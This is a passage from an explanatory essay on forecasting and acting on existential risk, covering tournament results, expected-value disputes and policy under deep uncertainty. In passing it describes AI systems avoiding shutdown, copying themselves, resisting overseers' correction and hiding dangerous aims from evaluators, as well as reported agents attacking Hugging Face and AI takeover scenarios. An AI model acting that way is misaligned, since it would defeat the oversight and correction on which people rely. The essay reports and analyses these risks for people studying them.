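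Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most useful was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. To show the effect of even a fairly informative question, it gave figures for two example participants, each with a question that had a 20% chance of a "yes".

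| Example participant | Now | If "yes" | If "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptical | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

In this example, the worried participant's estimate would still be 6.2% after the best news they are waiting for, higher than the sceptic's estimate after the worst. Both have named an observation that would change their minds, so it is unfair to complain that they won't say what would. But they named different observations, and each would change their minds only a little. Worried participants chose questions about whether research on making AI safe was succeeding, while sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

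The two groups were closer about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for most people. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, and people alive in 2045 will be able to see whether the worried group's date was badly wrong.

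In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute asked experts to build branching sets of questions in which each answer changes the probability of the next event. The work involved 21 AI experts. The researchers put the four most informative questions to the public, along with the one about a population below 5,000.

### Checking the forecasters on nearer events

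By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The clearest finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* is that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

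These misses count against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve, but they amount to little more than one piece of evidence, since all four questions measure the same thing. On green technology, forecasters instead overestimated progress. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

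The institute had hoped to find that people with good short-range forecasting records leaned towards one view of existential risk, but it found no correlation. A good record on 2024 is therefore no reason to trust someone's forecast for 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that assumes nothing will change. That rule does well because most of the alarming things that people ask about don't happen in any given year. It would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened.

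In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a standing panel of experts who repeatedly answer questions about AI. In 2030 the institute will also be able to score the next batch of the tournament's questions. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which usually means a system that matches people at most mental work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, both groups would again have underestimated AI, but that would not show how dangerous such a system was.

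### Results that would bear on an unstated route

Ruling out one route to catastrophe is weak evidence against an estimate that doesn't depend on any particular route. If a hostile system had ten independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success, blocking one would lower the chance that at least one succeeds only from about 65% to 61%. Testing something that every route needs gives stronger evidence.

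Researchers can already test some of these shared requirements. They can measure whether systems keep pursuing an aim after their overseers try to correct it, and how far behaviour in new situations departs from what developers trained. Engineers can test how long robots can run a power station without human help, an ability RAND's team thought any extinction plan would eventually require. If systems kept failing to meet these requirements while improving at everything else, estimates of the risk from AI should fall, even though nobody had specified how a catastrophe would happen.

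Higher AI scores on intellectual tests are much less relevant to the estimates. Both groups in the 2023 study already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so more evidence of ability would not show which group is right. The 2026 incidents also do not clearly settle the question about copying and shutdown, because OpenAI contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

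An absence of warning signs is harder to interpret, because a capable system might hide them. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI systems are developing dangerous aims, and evaluators notice nothing by 2030. If the evaluators had a 70% chance of noticing such aims, the estimate should drop to about 3%. If they had only a 10% chance, it should drop to about 9%. People who expect AI systems to hide dangerous aims successfully can therefore keep roughly the same estimate, but they should state that expectation before the results arrive.

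No near-term experiment would show whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity if people tried to stop it. Tests on weaker systems help answer that question only when combined with a guess about how the contest would change as the gap in ability grows, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that guess.

To test an estimate of unforeseen risk, researchers would need to list every serious hazard they can think of today, leave the list unchanged, and record how often a new hazard appears that it doesn't cover. Ord's example of the scientists of 1930 suggests about four such hazards per century. At that rate, the chance of seeing none would be 37% over the first 25 years and would fall to 5% only after about 75 years. Even then, the test would show only how often new hazards appear, and Ord's 1 in 30 depends just as much on how many of them could end humanity.

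## How to act on a risk that cannot be described

Governments and donors have to decide what to do about existential risk long before anyone could check how accurate the estimates are. Some people would act on a rough number, while others would use a range or keep the numbers out of public policy. A few philosophers would set probabilities aside and ask how well the evidence supports each possible danger.

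### Acting on a 1% credence

If the argument in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) is right, people can justify work on existential risk without showing that Ord's estimates are correct. Chappell argues that a 1% credence in a view of the future with enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous too. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project does 1 unit of good on one view of the future and a million units on another, and someone gives the first view 99% credence and the second 1%. The expected good is 0.99 + 10,000 units, and nearly all of it comes from the second view, which is probably wrong.

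Chappell was answering Thorstad's work on the "time of perils", the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The stakes of preventing a catastrophe are enormous only if something like this is true. If the risk stayed at one in six in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries, so preventing one catastrophe would gain little time. Thorstad had concluded that the hypothesis was probably false. Chappell replied that it would have to be vanishingly unlikely to defeat the case for enormous stakes, and that "probably false" falls far short of that.

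Thorstad answered in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10)*, where he called this way of arguing the nontrivial probability gambit. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God. The traditional reply is that some other god might punish exactly those believers, and nobody can settle the matter by naming more gods. Thorstad calls such a contest the naming game and offers his own example, the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols, a possibility he would happily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

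He does not think the time of perils is that silly, but the versions that produce enormous values combine four claims: the risk is now 10–20% a century, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by four or five powers of ten, and it will stay down for perhaps a million or a billion years. If each claim had a 20% chance given the ones before it, all four would have a 1 in 625 chance of being true. That is well below Chappell's 1%, but far above 10⁻¹⁵, which Thorstad suggests might still be too high.

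In the comments, Chappell pointed out that he had already made an exception for cases where an opposite scenario cancels the first, and said the time of carols was not remotely as credible as the time of perils. He added that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade anyone who thinks the probability is negligible. David Mathers argued that the probability isn't negligible, because people want to survive and will probably keep trying to reduce the risk, whereas hardly anyone will work towards compulsory carols. That is the sort of direct argument Thorstad had asked for, though it supports a fall in risk better than it supports a fall by a factor of 100,000.

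How steeply the risk falls matters a great deal. A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* objected that believers in the time of perils must give absurdly low probabilities to extinction in later centuries, but withdrew the objection after realising that the expected length of the future is infinite even if the risk declines gently, in proportion to one over the number of centuries. However, the expected length grows extremely slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risk is one in six this century, one in seven in the next, one in eight in the one after and so on, the expected survival over the next billion years is only about 72 centuries. Unless the population also grows enormously, astronomical stakes need the steep fall in risk that Thorstad doubts.

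### Running out of zeros

Thorstad also objects that defenders use the gambit repeatedly, for the size of the future population, the time of perils, and the moral theory of maximising expected value. Each use with a probability of 1% divides the expected value by 100. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, for example, supposes a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, which still leaves an expected 10⁴⁸.

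Whether the estimate remains large after these reductions depends on the starting figure. Multiplying by 1% a dozen times would reduce 10⁵² to 10²⁸, which is still vast. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth, and multiplying that by 1% eight times would reduce it to one. The large starting figures depend on people settling space or living as computer simulations, which is already speculative.

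Repeated use also lowers the chance of success to levels that some thinkers would ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet recommended discounting probabilities around 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of giving priority to the far future, have suggested that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If success also depended on a claim with a 1% chance of being true, the figure would drop to 1 in 10 million, below Borel's threshold, and with six such claims it would fall below Monton's.

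*A case against strong longtermism* calculates that if people accept the multiplication without any threshold, and there are 10²⁴ expected future lives, spending the entire annual output of the United States to lower existential risk by 1 in 200 trillion would be as good as giving the money to some of the most effective health charities. Nobody could tell whether a project had lowered the risk by that much or raised it by as much.

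Defenders can avoid most of these difficulties by counting only people alive today. At Thorstad's 1 in 600 risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be about 13 million. A government could reasonably spend a lot to reduce that number if it knew which measures would work.

### Whether refusing a number means choosing zero

Chappell (2024), in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, defended rough numbers in general. His main example was the suffering of shrimp, which most donors ignore. People who say such things can't be measured still have to decide where their money goes, and he thinks that in practice they go by gut feeling and give the neglected cause a weight of zero. By the same argument, someone who declines to estimate unforeseen risks and budgets only for the named ones is treating the unforeseen ones as impossible.

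titotal, the blogger who tested handicaps in chess, commented that a quantified analysis is often just a gut feeling with a number attached. Michael Dickens replied that the number at least makes the feeling easier to criticise. Both are right, but the number is useful only if readers remember where it came from. Chappell accepted that people may reasonably discount an estimate when the evidence behind it is weak.

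Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, argued that people need not choose between an explicit estimate and a hidden one, because they can suspend judgement about an action's total effect and decide on other grounds. For example, someone who has no idea how likely an AI project is to kill everyone could still oppose it because the people at risk never agreed to it. This answers the charge that refusing to give a number always means assigning zero, but it gives little help to an official deciding whether to spend $10 million or $10 billion.

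### Keeping the numbers out of policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using these estimates to justify restricting people, though not to academics or companies using them. A government that restricts people has to be able to explain why, and they think it should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

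Some critics of existential risk estimates see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to count. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by combining theory with observations of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

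Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that the two would need to make about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, for the first to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second. Those figures assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, a rough calculation gives about 100,000 under either rule, still far more than anybody will answer. So a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger and keep an excellent record.

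Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus but was giving her own views, disagreed in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), maintaining that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy. A summary of the piece mentions two benefits: forecasts let people track who has been right about AI progress, and they complement tools such as scenario planning. The first benefit is limited, since there was no link between accuracy on near-term events and views about extinction in the 2022 tournament.

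The statistical argument also applies to claims on the other side. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, questioned its claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. He asked how anyone could be sure of this if nobody can forecast that risk reliably. He readily agreed that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates.

### Choosing with a range

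Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A government can keep its current policy, spend 2 units on modest precautions that cut the risk by 40%, or impose severe restrictions that cost 30 units and cut the risk by 80%. The government believes the risk is between 0.1% and 10% but won't choose a single figure. The table adds the cost of each policy to the expected cost of the catastrophe under that policy. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best one at the same level of risk.

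| Policy | Cost if risk is 0.1% | Cost if risk is 1% | Cost if risk is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Modest precautions | 2.6 | 8 | 62 | 12 |
| Severe restrictions | 30.2 | 32 | 50 | 29.2 |

Modest precautions are the best choice at only one of the three levels, but they are never more than 12 units worse than the best choice. Analysts call such a policy robust. It suits a government whose advisers can't agree, because none of them would think it a terrible mistake.

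The method doesn't settle the dispute over the number, however. If the top of the range goes from 10% to Ord's one in six, the largest regret from modest precautions rises to about 39 and severe restrictions become the robust choice, so someone has to decide whether Ord's estimate belongs in the range. The government could also ask at what level of risk the best policy changes. Here it would carry on if the risk were below 0.5%, take modest precautions between 0.5% and 7%, and impose severe restrictions above that. It wouldn't need a precise figure, but it would still carry on if it accepted Thorstad's 1 in 600 and impose severe restrictions if it accepted Ord's one in six.

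When the range of estimates is wide, the choice of summary figure also matters. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several powers of ten. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, the mean is about 3.1%, although the risk is most likely 0.1%. A government that must act immediately and wants to minimise expected losses should still use the 3.1%, but one that can wait should first try to find out which of the two cases it is in.

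Scenario planning does not use probabilities. Planners describe several ways the future might go and look for policies that would work tolerably in all of them. For instance, they might check whether an emergency food plan would work after a war, an eruption or a failure of the electricity grid. But they can only use scenarios that somebody has written, so their plan might do nothing about a hazard in the unforeseen row of Ord's table.

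### Whether deep uncertainty favours carrying on

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody had much idea at the beginning what the printing press or the use of fossil fuels would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks that arguing about the far future makes people gloomier than they should be, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will hold together.

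In his Astral Codex Ten reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile alien starship approaching Earth. Somebody could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone. That would not make the chance of extinction 1%, because the items need not be equally likely and a clever person can lengthen the list at will.

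He also doubted that past cases could settle the question. None of a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent species has descended from an earlier human-like one and replaced it about a dozen times, which suggests a rate near 100%. Anyone who relies on either record has to argue that it is the right comparison.

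Alexander then made a similar mistake in the other direction. He wrote that someone who is totally uncertain whether a statement is true should give it 50%, and that anyone with a different figure has to present a specific case. Applying this rule separately to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will permanently rule over living humans" and "AI will do neither" gives three probabilities that add up to 150%. The rule's answers depend on how someone divides the possibilities, which was his own objection to the list of alien motives. He said his 33% estimate for extinction from AI came from thinking about the question a lot, so he was not relying on the rule himself.

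Cowen's better argument, which doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely, is that nobody can choose to keep things as they are. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. Turning away from AI would also carry unknown dangers, and AI might reduce some others. He is right that we should compare two uncertain futures, but his argument doesn't show that going ahead is safer. Ord puts all the risks other than AI at about 9% in total, and gives a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if somebody builds a superintelligence. On those figures, even a superintelligence that removed every other danger would add more risk than it removed. It might still be worth having for other reasons, and somebody else might build it anyway. Cowen worries that waiting would lead to a Chinese version.

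Tyler Cowen supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it. In the EconTalk interview *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he places the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions.

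### Sorting possibilities without probabilities

Gregor Betz, a philosopher who has written about climate prediction, thinks scientists should sometimes report what is possible without saying how likely it is. He distinguishes possibilities that scientists have shown to be consistent with what they know, possibilities they have ruled out, and possibilities that people have described but neither confirmed nor ruled out. An impact from a large enough asteroid belongs in the first group, burning coal until the oceans boil away in the second, and an AI takeover or a pandemic that kills everyone in the third.

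Sorting like this would show readers that Ord's figures of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war rest on very different evidence, though his table makes them look like measurements of the same kind. RAND's team took roughly Betz's approach, reporting which routes it could rule out and giving no probabilities for the others.

The scheme doesn't cover the unforeseen row, because nobody has stated the possibilities it contains. A government also can't use the scheme to decide how much to spend, since a possibility that nobody has excluded might have a 50% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because extinction remains possible whatever the government does.

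Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, recommends giving an argument from mere possibility no weight if the opposite effect is just as possible. For example, building a bridge might cause a nuclear war through some unimaginable chain of events, but it might equally prevent one. Ord and colleagues dismissed the danger of dropping a pencil in the same way. Hansson also suggests considering whether something is new, whether its effects have limits in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system that is in balance. These are reasons to take some possibilities more seriously than others before anyone has identified a mechanism.

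Hansson's questions give more reason for caution about self-copying AI systems and engineered viruses, which are new and could spread without limit, than about a new kind of bridge. They do not clearly justify slowing all invention to avoid unnamed hazards, because that could also prevent a vaccine or a way to deflect asteroids. The questions therefore support caution about particular kinds of technology more than caution about the unknown in general.

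### Measures that need no known mechanism

In a guide to disaster research for effective altruists, Nathaniel Cooke explains that specialists think a disaster depends on the hazard and also on who is exposed, how vulnerable they are, how well they can cope, and how they respond. An earthquake kills more people where houses are badly built and there is no warning system. People can improve most of these factors without knowing which hazard is coming. Food stores would help after a nuclear war, a large eruption or a crop disease, and an isolated island refuge might protect its inhabitants from several kinds of pandemic.

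Cooke also describes the work of Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated organisations. Perrow thought some accidents are inevitable where many parts affect one another in unexpected ways and trouble spreads quickly, because nobody can foresee every combination of failures. He recommended adding buffers and delays and making systems easier for their operators to understand. In the global economy, too, parts affect one another unexpectedly and trouble spreads quickly. A single ship stuck in the Suez Canal, for example, affected trade around the world. Spare capacity and larger stocks would make the economy less vulnerable to many different hazards.

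Such measures cost money every year, and Cooke notes that there is almost always a trade-off between short-term efficiency and long-term safety. Managers who face competition tend to cut the spare capacity first. Extra safety equipment also makes a system more complicated and creates new ways for it to fail, and it can make workers complacent or encourage managers to run things faster. Perrow wanted local operators to have more freedom in complicated systems, but central control in systems where trouble spreads quickly. His advice conflicts for systems that are both, which is where it matters most. He recommended abandoning those systems, which other scholars consider too fatalistic.

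Setting a safety margin requires some knowledge of the hazard. An engineer can build a bridge to carry three times its expected load only if someone knows what the load will be. Feynman rejected NASA's safety factor for the Shuttle's seals because the seals were never meant to erode. For an unnamed hazard, nobody can say what the margin should be measured in. The usefulness of refuges also depends on the hazard. They would help survivors of a disaster that passed, but not people hiding from an AI system that was looking for them.

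Deploying a new technology more slowly gives researchers time to discover how it could go wrong, and makes it more likely that small accidents will happen before large ones. It also delays the benefits. Suppose an AI system would save a million lives a year by improving medicine. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would need to lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000 to be worthwhile. That is about an eight-hundredth of Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, but about a thirteenth of the total risk on Thorstad's figures. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate might easily believe that a year's delay would lower the risk by that much, but neither figure is evidence that it would lower the risk at all. The delay could even increase the risk if only careful companies waited.

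Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that efforts to prevent a catastrophe will do more harm than good. Cooke gives the example of governments that have claimed emergency powers in ordinary disasters because they expected panic and disorder, fears that disaster researchers have found baseless. A government given sweeping control over AI to prevent extinction could become a permanent tyranny, which Ord also counts as an existential catastrophe.

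The difficulty is greatest when a measure reduces the risk from one mechanism and increases it from another. Allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI might stop terrorists from misusing it, but it would also give more power to whoever controls those companies. Suppose the policy would halve the risk of catastrophe from misuse and double the risk from concentrated power. It would lower the combined risk only if misuse made up more than two-thirds of it to begin with. An estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI doesn't show whether it does, so people who agree on that estimate could reasonably take opposite sides on the policy.
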